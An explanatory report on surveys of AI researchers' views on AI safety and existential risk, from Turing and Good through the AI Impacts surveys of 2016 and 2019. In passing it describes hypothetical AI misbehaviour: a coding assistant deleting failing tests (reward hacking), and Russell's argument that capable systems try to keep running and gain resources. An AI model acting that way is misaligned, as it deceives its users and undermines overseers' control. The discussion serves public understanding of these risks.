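# What AI researchers outside the effective altruism community think about AI safety and existential risk

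## Who counts as an outside expert, and how to read a survey of them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control over the future. The worry is nearly as old as computer science. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that increasingly capable machines were bringing "the dominance of the machine" closer. Organised research on the problem is much younger, and a good deal of it developed around effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. So when people hear that AI experts fear extinction, they often ask whether computer scientists with no ties to the movement share that fear, or whether it is mainly confined to the movement.

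### How effective altruists came to fund the field

Effective altruism did not start the field of AI safety by itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI with no academic post, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000, roughly a decade before the movement had a name. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the magazine Transformer, traces the modern field to him and to a few academics who brought the subject into universities, including the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and author of a leading AI textbook. Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in 2016. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) adds two other institutes: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (2012) and the Future of Life Institute (2014), to which Elon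 Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Most academics kept their distance. David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently they had dismissed the subject as "very fringe".

With little public money on offer, the field turned to donors, many of them effective altruists. The best known is Open Philanthropy, which began to fund AI safety in 2015 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger credits the organisation with having "jumpstarted the field". His example is a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a training programme that people around a Stanford student initiative were running on the side. The programme, now called MATS, began with five fellows. It now takes around 100 at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety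 and security. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, says that the EA community dominates the AI safety ecosystem.

Critics regard claims about AI risk as the doctrine of the effective altruism (EA) movement rather than as scientific findings. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of harms from present AI systems, made this charge early, writing in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022) that the movement's ideology was driving the research agenda of AI as a whole. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the community's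 web forums, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that EA ideas are "foundational" to the field, and that overlapping groups have merged into one community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge.

The suspicion extends to the surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that AI Impacts, the group behind the best-known series of surveys of AI authors, had taken money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that she could "denounce EA or something", and pointed out that she had written at length about the arguments against expecting AI to end humanity.

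A survey can test part of this dispute. If the concern exists only among people with financial or social ties to the movement, researchers without those ties should not report it. But a survey cannot show that a researcher without ties reached the opinion independently, since anyone can pick up an idea from a book or a colleague, nor can it show whether the opinion is true.

### What the words mean

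In its wide sense, "AI safety" covers all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find this definition appealing but at odds with how many people in the field talk. Some researchers use the term in a narrower sense, only for work on catastrophes. Testing a model before release to see whether it will help someone plan a cyberattack counts as AI safety in both senses, but checking a hiring program for bias against women counts only in the wide one. A researcher who tells a pollster that safety deserves more attention may mean either sense.

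Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. If a programmer tells a coding assistant to make a program pass its tests, and the assistant deletes the tests that fail, it has followed the instruction literally without doing what the programmer wanted. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists this kind of fault, known as reward hacking, among the five problems in an influential earlier paper that set the field's technical agenda. Misalignment is thus an everyday engineering problem, and it is also the mechanism behind many accounts of how AI could cause disaster.

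The standard illustration of existential risk is Bostrom's paperclip maximizer of 2003, an imaginary machine built to make paperclips that ends up turning everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. The term also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their own affairs. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption could cause this even if no machine seizes power. Because the term is so broad, survey estimates of the risk are hard to interpret. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey method acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents report is for literal extinction and how much is for severe disempowerment or other very bad outcomes.

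Near-term harms are those that present AI systems already cause or could cause, such as bias, disinformation, fraud, surveillance and job loss. One AI researcher surveyed for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gave the example of "Fake news and videos being created for social media" to sway voters.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks, though nearly every survey has its own definition. AI Impacts instead uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI is a much higher standard than AGI, so forecasts for the two are not interchangeable.

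### Where the line runs

One could decide who is inside the EA community by membership, funding, employer or opinion, and the same person often counts as inside by one of these criteria and outside by another.

Researchers' opinions about AI risk are the worst guide to whether they are outsiders. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, both warn that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. So does Russell. All three made their careers in mainstream computer science, and Hinton and Bengio did much of the work on neural networks that led to present systems. If being worried made them insiders, then by definition no outsider could be worried. Researchers who disagree about the risk also work together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), lists Hinton and Russell as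 contributors alongside Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society who has criticised the AI Impacts surveys for their "AI-doomer" perspective, and Arvind Narayanan, who holds that AI is a normal technology.

Funding is a better guide to who counts as an outsider, but it can also mislead. Coefficient Giving, an EA-linked funder, recently approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who made his name independently of the movement, set up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The funder's staff do not all think alike either. Berger, who now runs Coefficient Giving, writes that he at first doubted that his colleagues' work on AI risk was as important or as tractable as they believed.

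In this report, an outside researcher is an AI computer scientist who is not known to belong to the EA community, does not work for its organisations and does not get their main funding from it, whatever they believe about risk. A safety-focused researcher is someone who works mainly on reducing catastrophic or existential risk from AI, whether or not they belong to the EA community. Hinton and Bengio count as outside researchers for the work that made them famous. Russell is harder to classify because he founded a centre devoted to alignment, a field in which EA money is difficult to avoid. The same problem applies to any senior scientist who turns to safety late in their career.

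The rule applies only approximately to surveys, because pollsters usually draw their samples from lists of people who have published AI papers and seldom ask about ties to effective altruism. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 authors from six leading publication venues. O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, wrote to 99,516 authors with papers on the preprint site arXiv. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, separated safety researchers from academics and industry staff, but by job and not by affiliation.

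In the AI Impacts survey, the closest question to one about EA was how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, that the subject was a particular interest of theirs. AI Impacts treats that figure as a rough upper limit on the share of safety researchers among its respondents. The question is a poor measure of EA ties, because a fierce critic of the movement might choose the top answer, while an engineer who gives to EA charities but rarely thinks about superintelligence would not. Still, the result suggests that a broad sample of authors consists mostly of people who do not work on existential risk.

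### Three questions that sound like one

Much of the disagreement over what researchers think comes from mixing up how likely a catastrophe is, how much society should spend on preventing it, and what worries a person most. Suppose a researcher puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 1%. With eight billion people alive, that comes to 80 million expected deaths, and she may well want governments to spend heavily on prevention. If a pollster asks for her greatest worry, she may still name election disinformation without contradicting herself, because she can see it happening. A colleague who puts the chance at 20% may just as consistently oppose new spending, because he thinks nobody yet knows what research would help.

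Field asked 111 people with machine learning experience how far they agreed with nine statements. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These shares add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both items, at least one in five agreed with both. That is a sensible position, since someone can think the danger is exaggerated and still think researchers should be concerned about it. But a writer who quotes only one of the two figures can make the group look either alarmed or dismissive. The sample is small, and most of its safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

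Two widely quoted numbers are also easy to confuse. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 3% of researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. These results don't conflict, because the 5% is a probability and the 3% is a share of people. A researcher could give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about jobs.

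### Reading the percentages

The response rate is the share of invited people who answer, and it depends on what counts as an answer. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and report a rate of 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 who started the survey. Only 5,318 (5.3%) finished it, and the final analysis used 4,260 responses (4.3%). AI Impacts, comparing that survey with its own, puts the O'Donovan rate at 4%. It reports 15% for its own survey, counting everyone who entered any response; 14% reached the last question. The AI Impacts rate is higher on any of these counts, but comparing 15% with 7.6% understates the gap in completed surveys, because three in ten of the people counted in the 7.6% never finished.

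A low response rate makes a survey misleading only when the people who answer differ in opinion from those who do not, an error called non-response bias. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 researchers are worried about extinction and 500 are not. If 20% of the worried group and 10% of the other group reply, the pollster receives 100 worried answers and 50 unworried ones, and reports that two thirds of the field is worried when the true share is half. The response rate is 15%. If both groups had replied at 15%, the response rate would have been the same and the result correct. It is therefore useful to know why people did not reply. Dietterich declined the AI Impacts survey after he had read the questions and disliked their slant, and refusals of that kind can skew a result. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she does not answer strangers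 who send her more work. Refusals like hers tilt a sample towards less busy people, whatever they think of AI.

The wording of a question also affects the answers, which is called a framing effect. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of the extinction question, and the median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the version. Other changes in wording may have far larger effects. AI Impacts cites a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues in which respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of nearly a million. AI Impacts says that it knows of only one such result, and that nobody has shown the lower estimates to be more reliable.

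Some questions also ask respondents to assume something, such as that HLMI will exist, so the answers are conditional probabilities. A researcher who thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone ever builds HLMI, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if someone does, puts the overall risk of catastrophe from HLMI at 5%.

The figure a survey reports also depends on whether it uses the median or the mean. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. For example, if nine researchers put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 75%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16% (144 divided by 9). "The typical researcher says 5%" and "the average is 16%" are both true of this group. The mean is higher because of the few high answers. If the most worried researcher went from 75% to 99%, the mean would rise to almost 19%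 and the median would stay at 5%. Neither average shows that three of the nine put the risk at 1% or less and another three put it at 20% or more.

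## Computer scientists' views before the large surveys, 1950 to 2016

### Turing, Wiener and Good

The worry that machines might escape human control began among the founders of computing. Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, raised it in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio programme. He reasoned that thinking machines would soon outstrip people because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

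In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener imagined a machine that plays a war game to win. If the rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the country's survival. He compared this to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns. Researchers would now call both cases failures of alignment. Wiener also expected learning machines to develop strategies so quickly that they would baffle their programmers.

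I. J. Good, the chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, made the argument that later writers quote most. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most later writers date to 1965, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell us how to keep it under control. That condition is hard to meet, because if people are to learn the method of control from the machine, it has to be obedient before anyone knows how to make it so.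 Good nonetheless favoured building one, and he wrote in the paper's first sentence that human survival depends on doing so early.

The field did little with these ideas. Turing's essay was published only after his death, in a journal feature for hard-to-find documents. Wiener's *The Machine Age* (1949), written for the New York Times about smart machines and human labour, stayed in an MIT archive until 2012. These publishing delays prove little, and Good at least had the right audience. He presented his material in the AI sessions of an engineers' meeting in January 1963, according to a note of his reproduced in the blog post flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Yet half a century later, two leading AI researchers, Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, wrote in *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015) that nobody had done formal work to explore an intelligence explosion in depth.

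Some researchers were nevertheless worried, decades before the effective altruism community existed. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. Müller and Bostrom (2016) quote his brief account in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Of those who answered a question on the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs, about half called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial and a few called it overwhelming. Michie did not report how many people answered that question or what they meant by "substantial", so his result cannot be converted into a probability.

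Perhaps so little research followed because many researchers thought human-level AI was far off. In 2006 AI researchers met at Dartmouth College to mark fifty years since the conference that founded the field, and voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to figures that Müller and Bostrom obtained from the organisers, 41% of the 123 voters chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never".

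### The AAAI panel of 2008 to 2009

The first official response from the profession came in 2008, when the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American AI society, set up a panel on long-term futures. AAAI asked the panel to review concerns about loss of human control, and cited Good's writing on an intelligence explosion as one source of those concerns. The 25 members were established scientists, including Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Sebastian Thrun and Manuela Veloso. Dietterich, Horvitz, Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni were also members, and argued about the subject in public a few years later. Since effective altruism did not yet have a name, the panel is good evidence of outside opinion, though AAAI picked the members and did not claim they were representative.

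*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), by the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman, reported overall scepticism among the panelists about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" (a point at which machine progress outpaces human understanding) and large-scale loss of control. The subgroup that dealt with these fears wanted scientists to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Slow progress in AI was part of the reason for the scepticism. The panel met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975, during a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, to decide how to handle a sudden new power over genes. The chairs liked the symbolism but rejected the parallel, because AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

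The panel's members still agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex systems would help minimise unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion properly and find out how likely one was. For the shorter term, Horvitz and Selman listed privacy, machines that can explain their reasoning and uncertainties, smooth transfer of control between people and machines, and legal liability for autonomous systems that make costly mistakes. They also recommended defensive research against malware that learns about its victims, although they knew of no such attack.

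The interim report contains no votes or probabilities, so "overall skeptical" could mean that all 25 people put the risk near zero, or that 18 did and seven were uneasy.

### The argument of 2014 to 2016

Existential risk from AI became a subject of public dispute after Nick Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014 and famous people outside AI, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, warned that the technology might end humanity. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, disagreed. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He argued that a system that means people harm needs intentions, an understanding of human goals and some means of acting on the world, and that deep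 learning, the method behind the recent advances, provides none of these. It can tell whether a picture shows a cat without understanding what a cat is. He also gave the example of the Roomba, which he thought might have more volition than any other robot but does not know that humans exist.

Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, explained why he thought people overestimate machines. When a person labels a photograph "baby with a stuffed toy", we can safely assume that the person also knows where the baby is and how to pick it up. A program that produces the same label has no such competence. Brooks compared assuming that it does to seeing a more efficient car engine and expecting warp drive.

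This was a fair account of the systems of 2014, but it supports Brooks's conclusion less well than it seems to. He cited a study of 95 past predictions of human-level AI, in which experts had done no better than anyone else, as proof that "no one knows". He then predicted that it would most likely take centuries. He also argued against the idea of malevolent AI, which the people he was answering did not generally predict. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014), a defence of the concern, describes the danger as a side effect of what a capable system does, with no wish to harm anybody. It predicts human-level machines later than AI scientists tended to, but calls for research to start anyway, on the grounds that the research would take several decades.

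In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, which Robohub picked up in February 2015, Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought both might become real problems in hundreds or thousands of years, but he saw no way to work on either productively now. He worried more about jobs. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity*, he complained that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom". The Future of Life Institute recounts that he repeated the overpopulation comparison at a symposium with other leading researchers, using Alpha Centauri instead of Mars. In March 2016 he told Fortune that he did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to be on one, although he had already been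 on one at Asilomar.

The Mars comparison is mainly about whether early work can help, so a researcher can reject it and still think the risk is very low.

Dietterich and Horvitz took roughly that position. In *Rise of Concerns About AI* they doubted the intelligence explosion, which they thought conflicted with what computer scientists know about how much computation learning and reasoning require. They still wrote that computer scientists must keep investigating loss of control, however slight and distant the danger seems to them. They considered five nearer risks more urgent: programming errors, cyberattacks, systems that carry out commands too literally, clumsy handovers between machine and human operator, and the effect of automation on jobs and wealth. They also pointed out that a system need not be very intelligent to be dangerous if it controls weapons or financial markets without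 proper oversight.

The third of those risks weakens Ng's case. Dietterich and Horvitz named it after the sorcerer's apprentice, as Wiener had, and illustrated it with a self-driving car whose passenger asks to reach the airport as quickly as possible. A car that followed the request literally might drive at 125 miles an hour. They proposed building systems that work out what people intend and stop to ask when unsure. They observed that many stories about runaway superintelligence involve the same fault. If they were right, researchers could start on the distant problem by working on a present one. Horvitz has continued to hold that both deserve attention. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), which he wrote with co-authors including two other members of the 2009 panel, called both the short-term and long-term implications of AI critically important.

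In January 2015, many researchers who held this middle position signed a mildly worded open letter. Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) notes steady progress and large potential benefits, and calls for research on how to reap them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), the more than 70 first signatories included Dietterich, then president of AAAI, Horvitz, Stuart Russell, Google's Peter Norvig and the three founders of DeepMind, alongside Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. More than 11,000 people eventually signed. The letter shows that prominent computer scientists were willing to appear next to the best-known advocates of work on existential risk, but it is poor evidence that they expected a catastrophe. Dietterich and Horvitz signed it in the same year that they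 acknowledged the risk might be very small, and the attached research agenda, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots pointed out, also covered legal and ethical questions about autonomous weapons.

The first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI, a series planned to run for at least a century, followed in September 2016. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) had 17 authors, five of whom, including Etzioni, had been on the AAAI panel. It examined how AI might change transport, health care and education in a typical North American city by 2030. Stanford News' *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030* put an economic worry at the top of its account, which was how society should share the gains from an economy dominated by AI. Few researchers at the time expected superintelligence within 14 years, so the choice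 of horizon largely determined which risks the report would discuss.

Supporters of the concern answered the sceptics by citing other researchers. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* listed well-known professors and industry scientists who had spoken of extreme risk or a near-term singularity. Such a list disproves the claim that no serious AI researcher was worried, but it doesn't show how common the worry was. Two small polls were meant to measure that.

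### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

The philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran their survey in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 responses, counting anyone who belonged to two groups once in each. The first group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where many participants were critical of grand claims for the field. The second had attended two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence. The third was the Greek association of published AI researchers, and the fourth was the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, and they assumed that most people in the other two groups did not know them.

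They defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a lower bar than the one AI Impacts later set. Respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of HLMI. Then, assuming that HLMI would exist at some point, they estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of it, and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table gives medians for the years and the chances of superintelligence, and means for the outcomes.

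| Group | Responses | 50% chance of HLMI by | Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | On balance bad | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 17% | 18% |
| Artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 13% | 8% |
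| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 13% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom summarised the last row by writing that experts see about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad result (13% plus 18%). That figure mostly reflects the conferences, which supplied 115 of the 170 responses. Among the most-cited authors the same sum is 21%, and they put existential catastrophe at 8%, a third of the artificial general intelligence group's estimate. The Greek researchers put it at 6%, so the lower estimate is probably not limited to a few senior and largely American scientists.

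The four groups largely agreed on when HLMI would arrive but disagreed about what would come next. The people at the general intelligence conferences were far more confident than the most-cited authors that superintelligence would follow. The philosophy and theory group was critical of claims of easy progress but still put the chance of catastrophe at 18%, which doesn't fit well with the view that people worry about AI because they believe the hype.

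The 8% figure is the mean of only 29 people's answers, so two answers of 100% could have produced nearly all of it. The invitation said the results would go into Bostrom's book on superintelligence, which may have attracted some people and put off others. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. To check for non-response bias, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, 17 of them from the most-cited group, and got three more answers. The two from most-cited authors gave earlier dates for HLMI than their group had, but three answers are too few to show whether non-response biased the results, and the comparison covered only dates. Until AI Impacts surveyed a much larger group about outcomes in 2016, this was the best available evidence on whether leading AI researchers took existential risk seriously. It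 suggests that on average they gave it a modest probability, well above zero.

### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, objected to Bostrom's use of such surveys and organised his own. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, who are chosen for a long record of significant work in the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty fellows answered (41%). None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% never.

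Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. The subtitle of his MIT Technology Review article claimed that few of the people who should really know believe AI is a threat to humanity. Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Neither was neutral, since Russell had signed the open letter and Dafoe was a research associate at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Their main point was that Etzioni had not asked the fellows about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and Bostrom thought the typical expert's dates were too early, so by Etzioni's reading neither of them was worried about superintelligence. Russell and Dafoe added that even if most experts placed a catastrophe more than 25 years away, that would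 not be a reason to ignore it, just as it is not a reason to ignore climate change.

They were right that a question about dates cannot measure concern, as Russell's own answer shows. One of Etzioni's results is still relevant, because the quarter of fellows who said "never" had no reason to fear superintelligence, whatever they thought of the dangers of less capable systems.

Dafoe and Russell were less careful with the other poll. They wrote that more than half of the most-cited authors saw at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad. This figure combines existential catastrophe with outcomes that are only bad on balance, and the second category was the larger one in that group. The figure also rests on the same 29 people. The evidence available in 2016 showed neither that leading researchers as a group feared for human survival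 nor that they dismissed the idea.

Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he kept his position, which was closer to his opponents' than the headlines made it seem. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years. He and Russell still disagreed about how far in advance work on the risk has to begin. That depends on how long the work would take, which neither poll covered.

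## The first large surveys of AI authors, 2016 to 2022

Müller and Bostrom had picked four groups for their poll, and Oren Etzioni had used a society's list of honoured fellows, so critics could attribute either result to the choice of respondents. In spring 2016, a team led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts avoided most of that choice by writing to all the researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS (since renamed NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data.

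Researchers get on such a list by having a technical paper accepted, regardless of what they think about the future of humanity. Few of them can have belonged to the effective altruism movement, which was very small compared with machine learning in 2016. The organisers also know how many people they invited, so readers can calculate how many did not respond. However, a doctoral student with one paper counts as much as the head of a laboratory, and most people in robotics or the older branches of AI are not on the list.

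The organisers had closer ties to effective altruism. Three of the survey paper's five authors held posts at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and Open Philanthropy was one of the funders. The organisers wrote the questions but did not choose who would receive them.

### The 2016 survey

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and 352 (21%) responded. The paper appeared in a journal in 2018. The team offered a financial reward and did not mention the subject in the invitation, so that people with strong views on superintelligence would have no special reason to open it. The survey took about 12 minutes, and each person received a random subset of the questions.

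The team used public information to compare respondents with 399 people who had not replied. Respondents had 40% fewer citations on average (2,741 against 4,528) and had spent less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1), so the survey leans towards junior people, though the team calls the differences small. Neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected HLMI, but the paper doesn't report whether they predicted opinions about risk. A third of respondents had thought little or very little about when HLMI would arrive, so some answers were probably first guesses.

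The question that later writers quote most asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity, which ran from "extremely good" through a neutral middle to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median was 20% for the best outcome and 5% for the worst. Müller and Bostrom had used a similar scale but reported means, so the 5% does not show that conference authors were less worried than the most-cited authors, whose mean was 8%. Extinction was also only one example of an extremely bad outcome, so respondents could include others, such as a permanent machine-run dictatorship.

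Grace and colleagues then tested one argument for worrying by showing respondents an excerpt from Stuart Russell. Russell says that the concern is "the ability to make high-quality decisions", not machine consciousness. A machine picks the actions that score best on its objective, which may not match human values because those are hard to pin down. He argues that any sufficiently capable system will also try to keep running and to acquire resources, since both help it finish its task. He adds that if a system optimises a function of *n* variables and its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. For example, if a city tells a traffic system only to minimise journey times, the remaining variables include noise and pedestrian safety, and the system may worsen both to save drivers a few seconds.

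Seventy per cent of respondents thought the argument pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, although only 5% placed it among the most important in the field. The excerpt came with a famous professor's name and no counterargument, which may have raised agreement somewhat. Asked about the value of working on the problem now, 63% called it less or much less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and about 8% called it more valuable. Many respondents therefore agreed with Andrew Ng, who argued in 2016 that it was too early to start, but most did not share his view that the fear was "a phantom".

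They were more willing to support safety research in general. Grace and colleagues described it as AI research that aims mainly to minimise potential risks rather than make systems more capable, and their examples included work on long-term existential risks. According to the paper's text, 48% wanted society to prioritise such research more than it did, and 12% wanted it prioritised less.

The respondents were closer to the sceptics on the AAAI panel in their views on an intelligence explosion. Half thought the argument for one was unlikely or quite unlikely to be broadly correct. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of HLMI.

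### A gap of 77 years

The dates in the 2016 survey show how much a question's wording can change experts' answers. Most respondents forecast when HLMI would arrive, meaning when machines could do every task. A smaller group forecast the "full automation of labor", meaning when people could build machines to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about what would be possible, whether or not employers had replaced anyone.

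Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they can do every job. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). But the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years (by 2061) and a 50% chance of full automation within 122 years (by 2138).

The team randomly assigned the two questions to different people, and a 77-year difference between the groups is far too large to be due to chance. Perhaps "task" made people think of benchmarks, where machines were improving quickly, while "occupation" made them think of surgeons and plumbers. The respondents' forecasts for their own job are similarly odd. Those with a first degree from North America put HLMI 74 years away and the automation of AI research 124 years away, although a machine that does every task must also do AI research. For those who had studied in Asia,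 the figures were 30 and 109 years.

Grace and colleagues found a second framing effect, which came from how they asked about timing. They asked some respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a given chance of existing, such as 50%, and others for the chance that it would exist by a given year. Both methods measure points on the same probability curve, but the answers of respondents asked for a year implied earlier dates. The team had no evidence on which method was more accurate, so they averaged the two.

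The 2016 survey worded its question about outcomes in only one way, so nobody could tell how much the 5% depended on the wording. Rewording the question about timing moved the predicted dates by decades, so the 5% is better read as a sign that the typical respondent did not dismiss the danger than as a measurement of its size.

### The 2019 survey and the meaning of "safety"

Three years later, a partly overlapping team surveyed researchers from the same two conferences for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021). In autumn 2019 the team invited researchers who had papers at the 2018 meetings and people who had answered the 2016 survey. Of the 3,030 researchers invited, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Open Philanthropy again provided some of the funding, and several of the team worked at the Future of Humanity Institute.

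Respondents rated their familiarity with AI safety from 0 (first hearing of the concept) to 4 (having worked on it). Only 3% chose 0, 15% chose 4, and the average was moderate. By 2019, AI safety was therefore no longer obscure to people who published at these conferences, or at least to those who replied.

In 2019, some 68% wanted the field to give safety more priority, up from 47% in 2016 by the paper's count. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their new definition of safety, adopted after consulting safety researchers, may explain the rise. It covered work on "making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy" and better at following the operator's intentions. An engineer who teaches a car's cameras to cope with snow is doing safety research by that definition. She might not be by the 2016 definition, which excluded risk reduction that comes from making systems more capable, because better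 vision is a capability. The 2016 examples also included existential risk, which would have put off anyone who thought the subject was science fiction.

Respondents also rated, from 0 to 3, how far they would trust various organisations to act in the public's interest if those organisations could strongly shape advanced AI. Non-governmental scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored highest, with averages above 2. The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft scored higher than the other companies, and Facebook scored lowest of the American ones. Researchers working in the United States gave the American military 0.73. In a survey the year before, the American public had given it 1.56 and the United Nations 1.06.

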